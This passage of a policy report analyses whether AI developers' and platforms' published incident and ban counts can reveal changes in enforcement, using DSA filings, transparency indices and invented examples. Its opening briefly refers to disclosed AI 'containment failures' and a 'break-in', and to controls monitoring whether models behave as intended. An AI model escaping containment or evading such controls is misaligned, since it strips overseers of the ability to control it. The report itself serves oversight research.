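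A lack of disclosed incidents is equally hard to interpret. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that this did not mean Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had had none. Ranking companies by their number of disclosed incidents would have made the two most open companies look the worst.

Elections attract attention in the same way. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* is based on a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had given users false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections. The entry exists because Ekō tested the chatbots and the press covered the results. The chatbots may have given equally bad answers a year earlier, when fewer people were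 checking.

The entry also combines four companies' products. The monitor would still have had one entry if one company had fixed its chatbot before the study, and might have had four if Ekō had published a separate study of each chatbot. Software wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event was an incident instead of a hazard. A new version of that software could sort similar articles differently, which would change the incident and hazard totals even if the news stayed the same.

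### When more reports mean better reporting

A rise in reports can also be a good sign. The best-known evidence is *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The better-led units had higher recorded error rates, contrary to Edmondson's expectation, and rates differed about tenfold between units. A second researcher, who did not know the rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Units where people talked openly about mistakes tended to have high recorded rates.

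Edmondson concluded that openness affected how many errors came to light. Her study shows that ranking the units by recorded errors could have penalised the ones that were best at finding errors. It does not prove that the open units were safer, because the sample of eight units was small and she could not measure unrecorded errors.

AI developers are just starting to build such a reporting culture. Only three of 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters. If each of the 13 had ten incidents a year and the number of reporting companies grew from three to nine, the published total would rise from 30 to 90 without any model becoming more dangerous.

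After the break-in, METR urged developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A developer that followed METR's advice would probably find more incidents than one that did not, and would look worse in any simple comparison of counts. If regulators or journalists treated the higher count as proof of carelessness, other developers would have a reason to log fewer incidents.

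Companies could also misuse this argument by attributing every increase to better reporting. Readers can test this claim by comparing minor incidents with severe ones, which are harder to overlook or conceal. If reports of near misses triple while severe incidents stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both triple, the models or the company's controls have probably worsened. California's figures will rarely allow this comparison, because most near misses fall below the reporting threshold.

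## Whether the platform findings apply to AI developers

In 2023 the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI developers publish transparency reports like those of social media platforms. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, asked developers to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect it, report how often it occurred and assess how well their filters and enforcement worked. They thought this was feasible because a company can estimate frequency from a small sample of conversations and use software for much of the sorting.

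*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design for transparency reports by AI developers, drawing on the strengths and faults of platform reports. The better platform reports put information in one place, structured it clearly and explained its context. But the platforms decided what to include, used different indicators from one another and often left out their methods. The paper therefore proposes a uniform list of indicators that AI developers would not choose themselves, and suggests that governments collect the reports in one database.

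AI developers have adopted only part of the platforms' approach to reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI publish half-yearly figures on fixed pages, but each chooses its own indicators, and the figures cover the company's actions without estimating how often its models produced harmful output. American state laws have not filled the gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they require information such as summaries of training data, safety frameworks and disclosures about risk assessment. Bommasani and colleagues counted 88 technology companies that had published transparency reports by 2021, but noted a steep decline after that in new voluntary reporting by major platforms, which were supposed to serve as the model.

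### The argument from platforms to AI

The case for expecting the same trouble at AI developers runs as follows:

1. Published platform figures have failed to settle whether the companies' conduct changed.
2. They failed because the categories were broad, the figures pooled many different actions, and the companies controlled the definitions.
3. The figures that AI developers publish have the same features.
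4. Therefore, AI developers' figures can also fail to settle whether conduct changed.

Platform figures have sometimes reflected changes in a company's behaviour. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, its count of actions against hateful content on Facebook fell to its lowest level since 2018. The argument here is only that such figures sometimes fail when it matters, as in the 2024 European elections, when even daily records could not show whether the largest platforms had become stricter.

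The claim that pooling hid the change is easier to challenge. Platforms also left many actions out of their records in late 2025, and if missing records were the real problem in 2024 too, an AI developer with good record-keeping might avoid it. Nobody has shown which cause mattered more. However, pooling would have been enough by itself at least at TikTok, where the removals the company announced for the election came to 0.06% of its daily volume, so even a complete record would have looked level. The premise should therefore be that pooling was sufficient to hide a change of that size, which leaves open whether it did. This version also applies more easily to AI developers, because it depends on arithmetic and not on the quality of one company's software.

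Whether the platform findings apply to AI developers' figures depends on the figure, so each one has to be assessed separately. Anthropic's ban total combines every rule and every country, so if bans for election interference had tripled from 1,000 to 3,000 in the first half of 2026, the total would have risen by only about 0.02%. OpenAI's count of police referrals covers a single rare action, so a change could well stand out once there are figures for several periods.

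The conclusion is only that AI figures *can* hide a change in developer behaviour. It does not show that any AI developer's total has done so, or how likely that is. The invented examples earlier in the report already established the possibility without any evidence from platforms. The platform evidence adds that real enforcement campaigns can be small enough, compared with real totals, to go unnoticed in them. It is unknown whether the proportions are similar at AI developers, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its election-related bans alongside a total.

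### Conditions that differ

Social media platforms and AI developers publish their counts under different conditions. Some of these differences affect whether a total changes when the company's behaviour does, and others affect whether anyone could discover a change in behaviour that the total doesn't reflect.

| Condition | Largest platforms in the EU | AI developers | Effect for AI developers |
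|---|---|---|---|
| Common legal template | Since July 2025 | Only for services under the Digital Services Act | Masking more likely |
| Duty to publish | Yes | No, for most figures | Masking more likely |
| One public record per decision | Yes, with gaps | None for most account bans | Masking more likely |
| Companies with comparable figures | Eight large social media platforms | Often only one | Masking somewhat harder to discover |
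| Outside evidence | Many posts are public | Conversations are private | Masking harder to discover |
| Safety work inside the product | Some, such as feed ranking | Much of it, inside the model | Less conduct in any total, but more offsetting |

#### Templates and itemised records

A template with fixed categories prevents a company from hiding a small, sensitive category inside a large one. Most AI figures lack this protection. But a template also needs clear counting rules, as the user numbers in the first harmonised EU reports show. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* reports that Google counted 47 million Dutch YouTube users, although Google's own rule of thumb, a country's population plus its active enterprises, gives about 26.5 million. Google complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count. A template for AI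 developers with a field for "banned accounts" would risk the same confusion if it didn't specify whether blocked sign-ups count.

The lack of individual records probably matters more. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of the EU's Transparency Database, points out that earlier transparency efforts gave outsiders only aggregate information about moderation, covering six months or more. AI developers still mostly publish only aggregates. Half-yearly totals would have hidden LinkedIn's burst of election enforcement in September 2024. Privacy is not a decisive objection to similar records for chatbots, since the platform records contain neither the post nor the user's name. A developer would still have to word its reasons carefully, because a detailed explanation of a ban could reveal what someone had told the chatbot in confidence.

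#### Comparison and outside evidence

A company's figure is easier to interpret when several other companies publish the same one. If a wave of spam raised removals by a third at seven platforms and an eighth reported no change, readers would have good reason to ask whether the eighth had cut back. They cannot compare worldwide ban totals in this way, because Anthropic publishes one and OpenAI does not. The small size of the AI industry makes it easier for journalists and ministers to watch each company closely, as they did with OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but that attention usually comes after something has gone wrong.

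Narayanan and Kapoor thought that reports were more urgent for AI than for social media because researchers can see much of what people post but not what they ask a chatbot. This privacy makes it harder to prove later that a total missed a change in conduct, although it doesn't make the total less sensitive to such changes. Researchers can partly make up for the lack of access by using NCMEC's own count of the child-safety reports it receives and by testing the model directly with their own questions.

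#### Safety work inside the model

Developers don't publish totals of changes in how their models answer, so there are no such figures to mask. But changes made inside the model can also affect the totals that do exist.

Suppose 100,000 people try to misuse a chatbot in a half-year and the developer bans half of them. It then trains the model to refuse more reliably, which discourages 50,000 of these people from trying in the next half-year, and it bans everyone who still tries. The developer has become stricter in two ways, yet it reports 50,000 bans in both periods. Platforms can produce the same effect by preventing abuse, but a chatbot developer has more opportunities to prevent it because its own product writes the answers.

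### When silence is bad news

Companies publish most AI figures voluntarily. This would matter less if readers could safely assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out, and a result in economics implies that they can. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, in papers about sellers who know more about a product than the buyer does.

Suppose five developers detect 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the abuse on their services. Each knows its own figure and can publish it or say nothing. If all five were silent, readers would assume the average, 50%, for each of them. The developers at 90% and 70% would therefore publish, to avoid being thought average. Readers would now assume 30% for the three that were still silent, so the one at 50% would publish too. The average of the last two is 20%, which gives the developer at 30% a reason to publish. Readers could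 then infer that the only silent developer left is the one at 10%. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked in practice, companies would disclose without a law requiring them to.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every company knows its own figure, and readers know that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Companies can stay silent but cannot lie, because readers can check what they publish.
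- Everyone agrees which figures are good news.
- Readers are suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

#### Readers who do not know what a company measures

The first assumption is the weakest for AI developers. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway if some companies have nothing to disclose and readers cannot tell which ones.

Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five detection rates (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), and only one of each pair has measured its rate. The five that have not measured have no rate to publish, and their average is 50%. If the measured developers at 10% and 30% also stay silent, the average of the seven silent developers is about 41%. Those two are better off staying silent, while the measured developers at 50%, 70% and 90% are better off publishing. No developer then gains by changing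 its choice, and outsiders would assume that a silent developer detecting 10% of abuse detects about 41%, which is close to the 50% average for all ten.

When an AI developer does not publish a figure, readers often cannot tell whether it has one. OpenAI must know roughly how many accounts it bans, so it has presumably chosen not to publish a worldwide total. But readers cannot know whether it measures how often ChatGPT gave voters in one country the wrong polling date. A company that measures ten things can also publish only the three that look best, and readers who do not know about the other seven will not notice that they are missing.

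The same problem applies to how detailed the published figures are. A company that publishes one half-yearly total leaves out 26 weekly totals and every breakdown by country and type of abuse. Assuming the worst about every omission would be unreasonable, since no company publishes everything.

#### Figures without a good direction

Unravelling also requires a figure that companies clearly want to be high or clearly want to be low. A detection rate meets this condition, but a ban total doesn't, because a high total can reflect strictness, heavy abuse or frequent mistakes. If readers can't agree on whether a high or low ban total is worse, OpenAI has little reason to fear that they will assume the worst about its own.

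Developers also have reasons not to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to object to the expense of hiring experts, the reputational and legal risk, and giving competitors information about how people use their products. They replied that reports are meant to expose poor harm prevention, and that the public would gain from more competition. These are good reasons to want reports, but the company would still face the expense and the risks. A developer with a mediocre figure and cautious lawyers may decide not to publish, even though its record is far from the worst.

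Bommasani and colleagues note that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to verify their reports. The number of bans an AI developer reports is at least as hard to verify.

#### When a company stops publishing

Readers can learn more from a missing figure if the company used to publish it, because they know it can be measured. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. CDT, an American digital-rights group, cites a report that Google broke a 2023 promise to publish a report for every significant new model (CDT, 2025). It calls purely voluntary commitments "inherently unstable" because a company's incentives can change after it makes them.

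Readers who notice a missing report learn only that something may be wrong. The company's conduct could have worsened, its transparency team could have shrunk, or a lawyer could have advised against publishing. The reports may also stop just when the company's behaviour changes, which is when the next figure would be most useful to readers tracking conduct over time.

### What the Transparency Index adds

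If unravelling worked well in practice, most developers would disclose nearly everything and only the worst would hold back. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney scoring 14. The index covered five members of an industry body for leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

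The average had been 58 a year earlier, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. The set of companies changed too. The fall in the average could therefore come from these changes rather than from AI companies becoming much more secretive, just as a moderation count can change because its definitions did.

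Falling participation is better evidence of a retreat. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. But a company may refuse without having bad news to hide. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Anthropic submitted no report, so the researchers gathered its public information themselves. It scored 46, while OpenAI, which submitted a report, scored 35.

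Five of the indicators concern the rules on what users may do with a model, and one of these is whether the developer publishes statistics on how it enforces those rules. Anthropic was the only company to meet all five. Meta met only the two that every company met, which did not include the one on enforcement statistics. The researchers had based these indicators partly on platform practice and gave Meta's own enforcement report for Facebook and Instagram as an example. Meta had published such figures for its platforms for years but did not do so for its AI model.

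Even companies that earn this point, such as Anthropic, which publishes a ban total without a breakdown, may leave readers unable to detect a change. A yes-or-no indicator is a sensible way to score 13 companies on 100 subjects, but a developer could gain the point without making its counts any less likely to hide a change. The index also found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, so readers usually lack the usage figure they need to turn a ban total into a rate.

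### If mandatory reports also failed

The records that EU law required around the 2024 elections did not settle whether platforms had changed their behaviour, while Meta's voluntary quarterly figures clearly showed a change in early 2025. On this evidence, a legal duty to report is neither necessary nor sufficient for reporting to reveal a change. Detailed categories and a long history of comparable figures mattered more.

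This is a strong objection to relying only on a law like the EU's for AI developers, but a weak one to having a law at all, because it overlooks what happens when a company loses interest in reporting. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company stopped publishing comparable worldwide figures for eighteen months. During that gap, in November 2023, X still published its first report under the Digital Services Act, which appears in the European Commission's list. X's EU report included figures the company might never have volunteered. Bommasani and colleagues found in it that X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish and several other languages.

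Compulsory records also revealed how bad the data were. Researchers could compare LinkedIn's report with its database filings, and find that the report listed 27 times as many actions, only because the law required both. Anthropic's ban total could be wrong by the same factor, and nobody outside the company would find out. Tessa and colleagues concluded from their election study that the EU needs stronger enforcement and better data access, which assumes that the duty to report remains.

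The United States may find it harder to impose such a duty, because companies can challenge laws that force them to publish information under the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech. A requirement to publish plain counts might be easier to defend than one to publish a company's opinion of its own risks, but American courts have applied different tests to different kinds of disclosure.

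### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. One product is now subject to both platform rules and an AI developer's safety work, although the additional duties apply only from the turn of the year.

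It was legally unclear whether a chatbot counted as a search engine. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT writes an answer, whereas a traditional search engine returns a list of links. But under the Act's definition, a search engine is a service whose users can enter a query and have it run across, in principle, the whole web, which ChatGPT's search feature allows. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

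OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million and up from the 120.4 million it had disclosed the previous October. Readers can use these numbers to roughly estimate safety actions per user, which they generally can't do with AI developers' worldwide figures. If OpenAI's count of safety actions in the EU had stayed level while its users grew by about a third, it would have taken about 24% fewer actions per user. This calculation is approximate because many people use ChatGPT without searching the web.

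#### No general duty to file statements of reasons

The designation does not by itself require OpenAI to file a record of each decision in the Transparency Database. The *Digital Services Act* puts the duty to publish transparency reports in a section that covers all intermediary services, including search engines. Article 17, which requires companies to give users a statement of reasons, is in a later section on hosting services. Article 24(5), which requires companies to send those statements to the Commission, applies only to "providers of online platforms".

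Online platforms include only services that spread users' material to the public, and an ordinary ChatGPT conversation is private. If a court decided that storing such conversations made ChatGPT a hosting service, OpenAI would owe users a statement of reasons for any restriction but would still not have to file it in the database. OpenAI's duties may differ for features that let users publish things, such as customised chatbots or a public forum. If one of these counts as an online platform, OpenAI must file its restrictions in the database, whatever happens to the search engine.

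The EU database, the most complete public part of the system, will therefore probably omit the bans that matter most for a chatbot. If OpenAI closed 5,000 accounts for using private conversations to plan a disinformation campaign, none of the closures would have to appear in the database. The public would see them only in the totals in OpenAI's transparency report.

#### What will change from 2027

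OpenAI will have to publish those totals at least every six months instead of once a year. Its first report as a very large search engine is due within six months of the designation, by the end of February 2027. Google Search and Bing have published reports in the same category since October 2023. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers a full year, so readers will have no earlier half-year figures to compare with the first six-month report.

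More frequent totals will help only a little during an election. France, for example, is due to elect a president in April 2027. OpenAI will probably publish its figures for that month by the end of August, as part of its totals for January to June.

The scope of the report is also uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's different functions, and that the chat function's status remains open. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. If OpenAI counted a ban only when the misuse involved a web search, the total could change because ChatGPT searched the web more or less often, even if enforcement stayed the same.

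Other new duties could be more useful than the totals. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to elections, minors and public security every year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors must examine its compliance. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study the risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate Google's AI-written search summaries.

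A researcher could ask OpenAI for weekly counts of election-related enforcement before and after a vote, and for the dates when its rules changed. These data would supply much of what the public totals omit. The request would have to concern a risk the Act recognises, and OpenAI could object on privacy or trade-secret grounds. The right to request data covers only designated services, so researchers cannot currently use it to get comparable records from Anthropic.

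## What a report must contain for a change to show

AI developers could include weekly counts and the dates of their rule changes in their public reports. The details a report needs depend on what is hiding the change. For example, weekly figures do not fix a vague category, and defining the category more clearly does not reveal abuse that the company missed.

### A remedy for each cause

Half-yearly totals obscure short changes, so a report needs figures for shorter periods. In a weekly series, the two weeks of doubled enforcement in the earlier example would show twice the usual count. The company could still publish twice a year if each report listed all 26 weeks. It should count each action in the week it made the decision, so that filing backlogs do not distort the series.

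A company could instead publish separate figures for important events, such as the four weeks before a vote. This works for elections, whose dates are usually known in advance, but less well for incidents, because the company would choose which weeks to report afterwards and could leave out the worst ones. A full weekly series lets readers choose the weeks themselves.

A large total can hide a change in a small category, so a report also needs narrow categories that stay the same over time. A breakdown helps little if most actions fall outside it. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) compared the totals in Instagram's first four reports under the Digital Services Act with the categories listed beside them. The first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the listed categories came to only 4.9 million, leaving 94% without a named category. The second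 report listed spam separately, and the number without a named category fell to 1.4 million.

A report needs a denominator to reveal offsetting. The number of users is the easiest to provide and can expose oddities. In late 2025 Pinterest filed about two statements of reasons per monthly user, compared with about 0.5 in the Transparency Database's early data, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The per-user figure roughly quadrupled, but the later period was 184 days long and the earlier one 100, so the daily rate roughly doubled.

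In the earlier example, where abuse doubled while detection halved, the company would have needed to estimate how much abuse it missed, and user numbers would not have helped. A company can make this estimate by having people check a random sample of the conversations its software did not flag. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations and the software correctly flags 20,000 that break the rules. Reviewers check 100,000 of the others and find 100 violations, or 0.1%. The software therefore missed about 10,000 violations and caught about two-thirds of the total. Because of sampling error, the number missed could be anywhere from about 8,000 to 12,000, which puts the share caught between roughly 63% and 71%. The estimate would still leave out abuse that the reviewers failed to recognise.

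An overall rate can also move because the mix of cases changed. Companies can address this by giving separate rates for each product and user group, such as free users, paying users and businesses that use the API. Sekwenz and colleagues found that one line of an Instagram report combined Instagram's and Facebook's measures against business content, while the tables around it covered only Instagram. The breakdown must also separate the groups whose rates differ. In the mix-shift example, the rates depended on whether software or investigators had flagged the account, so a breakdown by product alone might not have revealed the fall in both rates.

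If a company changes its definitions, readers need both a dated log of the changes and the earlier figures recalculated under the new definitions. Instagram's third report had separate lines for drugs and firearms, with a combined 44,448 removals. The fourth replaced them with one line for restricted goods and services, with 145,910 removals. The new line may include goods that neither old line covered, so readers cannot tell whether removals really tripled. A recalculated figure for the third report would have shown whether they did.

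If a company cannot recalculate earlier figures, for example because it did not record the warnings it now counts, it can publish figures for one period under both definitions. This shows how much of the difference comes from the new definition. The log should also include changes to enforcement thresholds, detection tools and the number of reviewers, since these are changes in conduct.

### A half-year ban report, redrawn

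The invented chatbot company banned about one million accounts in each half of the year. Its original report for July to December contained one figure, 1,000,000 banned accounts. In this example, a country where the company operates voted on 14 November. A fuller report would list every week and every category, but a few lines of invented weekly averages are enough to show the difference.

| | The four weeks before the vote | The other 22 weeks |
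|---|---|---|
| All bans, worldwide | 38,208 | 38,508 |
| Bans for election interference in that country | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, users of the chatbot app | 20 | 320 |
| Of these, users of the API | 80 | 80 |
| Accounts detected interfering in the election | 900 | 450 |
| Estimated number of such accounts missed | 100 (50–200) | 50 (30–80) |

The log of rule changes has one relevant entry. From 17 October to 13 November, a second reviewer had to approve every ban of an app user for election interference. The definition of a ban did not change.

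Readers can now see that the company enforced its election rules less strictly just before the vote. It detected twice as many offending accounts as usual but banned a quarter as many, so the share of detected accounts that it banned fell from 89% to 11%. If the report had given only the number of bans, the drop could have meant that there were fewer offenders or that they were hiding better, but the estimates of missed accounts make both explanations unlikely. Bans of API users stayed the same, which suggests that the new rule for app users caused the drop. Readers could not have seen any of this in the original report, because the drop lowered the half-yearly total by only 1,200 bans, or 0.12%.

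Readers cannot tell from the redrawn report why the company added the second review. The company may have wanted to avoid banning legitimate campaigners, or to please a candidate whose supporters were breaking the rules. The report also still relies entirely on the company's own figures.

### Guidance for generative AI

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, already recommends parts of such a report in its voluntary guidance, *Transparency reporting for generative AI*. The guidance says all companies should publish how much abuse they found and acted on, how many accounts were involved, and how many reports they made to authorities. It also encourages AI developers to give separate figures for material found in training data and material from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate figure for training data would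 have prevented the misunderstanding about Amazon's 380,000 reports.

The guidance also suggests that developers count rejected prompts and closed conversations, which ban totals leave out, and explain policy changes and how they compile their figures. But it does not recommend weekly figures, estimates of missed abuse or recalculations of earlier figures. A developer could follow it and still publish a half-yearly total that hides a two-week lapse. The guidance lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages among its examples of robust reporting, although neither page would reveal such a lapse.

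### Checks by outsiders

The simplest outside check is to compare two records of the same actions, as researchers did with the platforms' figures for late 2025. Tessa, Amram, Monreale and Cresci had earlier proposed such checks in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. They acknowledge that the checks test only whether the records agree, because the platform wrote both. If the platform left the same 10,000 removals out of both records, they would still match.

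Their second proposal is for a regulator or approved researcher to obtain the moderated posts, use AI to classify the violations, reconstruct the statements the platform should have filed and compare them with the ones it did file. This could reveal missing actions and wrong labels. The AI will also make mistakes, so a mismatch is a reason to examine a case more closely but does not prove misreporting. Applying the method to a chatbot would require access to private conversations, which is much harder to justify.

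Researchers who request internal data under the Digital Services Act must belong to a research institution and commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The public could therefore learn that a total had hidden a change even if the data stayed confidential. The process has been slow so far. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. At that speed, researchers are more likely to get data for explaining an election afterwards than for monitoring it as it happens.

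Very large platforms and search engines must also be independently audited at least once a year, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and non-confidential versions of the reports were made public (*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026)).

An auditor with access to internal records could check a company's counts, sampling and log of rule changes. But these audits test whether the company meets its legal obligations. A company with an accurate half-yearly total may meet its reporting obligation even if the total hides a lapse, unless regulators require auditors to look for changes within the period.

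#### The US commitments of September 2026

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks those controls. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

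In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The commitments described in these accounts do not cover published counts. An auditor might discover that a developer had become worse at detecting cyberattacks while its ban total stayed level, but it would report this to the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's later description of the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". This description is broader but adds no duty to inform the public.

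### The costs of more detail

Detailed figures can help the people a company is trying to stop. If a fraud group opens 5,000 accounts with a new trick and the weekly count of fraud bans does not rise, the group learns that the trick probably works. Publishing the figures three months later removes most of this advantage. Delay is less useful for descriptions of detection methods, which help abusers for as long as the company uses those methods. The Tech Coalition advises companies not to reveal details that offenders could exploit. A company can follow this advice in a log of rule changes by giving the date and direction of a change in an enforcement threshold, but not the threshold itself.

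Small numbers can endanger privacy. If a developer reported one police referral in a small country in a particular week, people who knew about a police visit then might guess whom it concerned. Delaying publication does little to prevent this, because they could still make the connection months later. Publishing a range such as "fewer than ten" helps if readers cannot work out the exact number by subtracting the other categories from the total. But ranges can hide changes. OpenAI's range of 0–249 for American national-security requests would be the same whether it had received five requests or 240.

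User numbers by product and country could show competitors where a developer is growing. The developer could avoid this by publishing an index that sets the first period at 100, so that readers see the relative change but not the number of users. It could also give the exact figures only to auditors or approved researchers. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, says that researchers' access must be balanced with users' privacy and businesses' legitimate interests. If access is confidential, however, the public depends on a few people to notice a change and report it.

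Delayed publication, ranges and confidential access do little to reduce a company's workload, because it still has to produce the figures. Weekly counts should take little work if the company already records the date of every action. Checking samples takes more work. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 conversations would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person, and each new estimate would require another check. Even a change of format takes time, and the European Commission gave companies more than a year to adapt to its common template. Lawmakers could apply the most demanding requirements only to the largest developers.

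Companies may also start to manage the numbers, and more detailed reports may make this easier. A developer that expects outsiders to examine the four weeks before a vote could move reviewers from fraud to election cases for those weeks. It could also ban many easy cases to raise its count and ignore the difficult ones. Publishing figures late or as ranges does not remove this incentive. Auditors can weaken it by checking weeks and categories that the company cannot predict, but a company will always have some reason to improve a figure that affects its reputation without improving its conduct.
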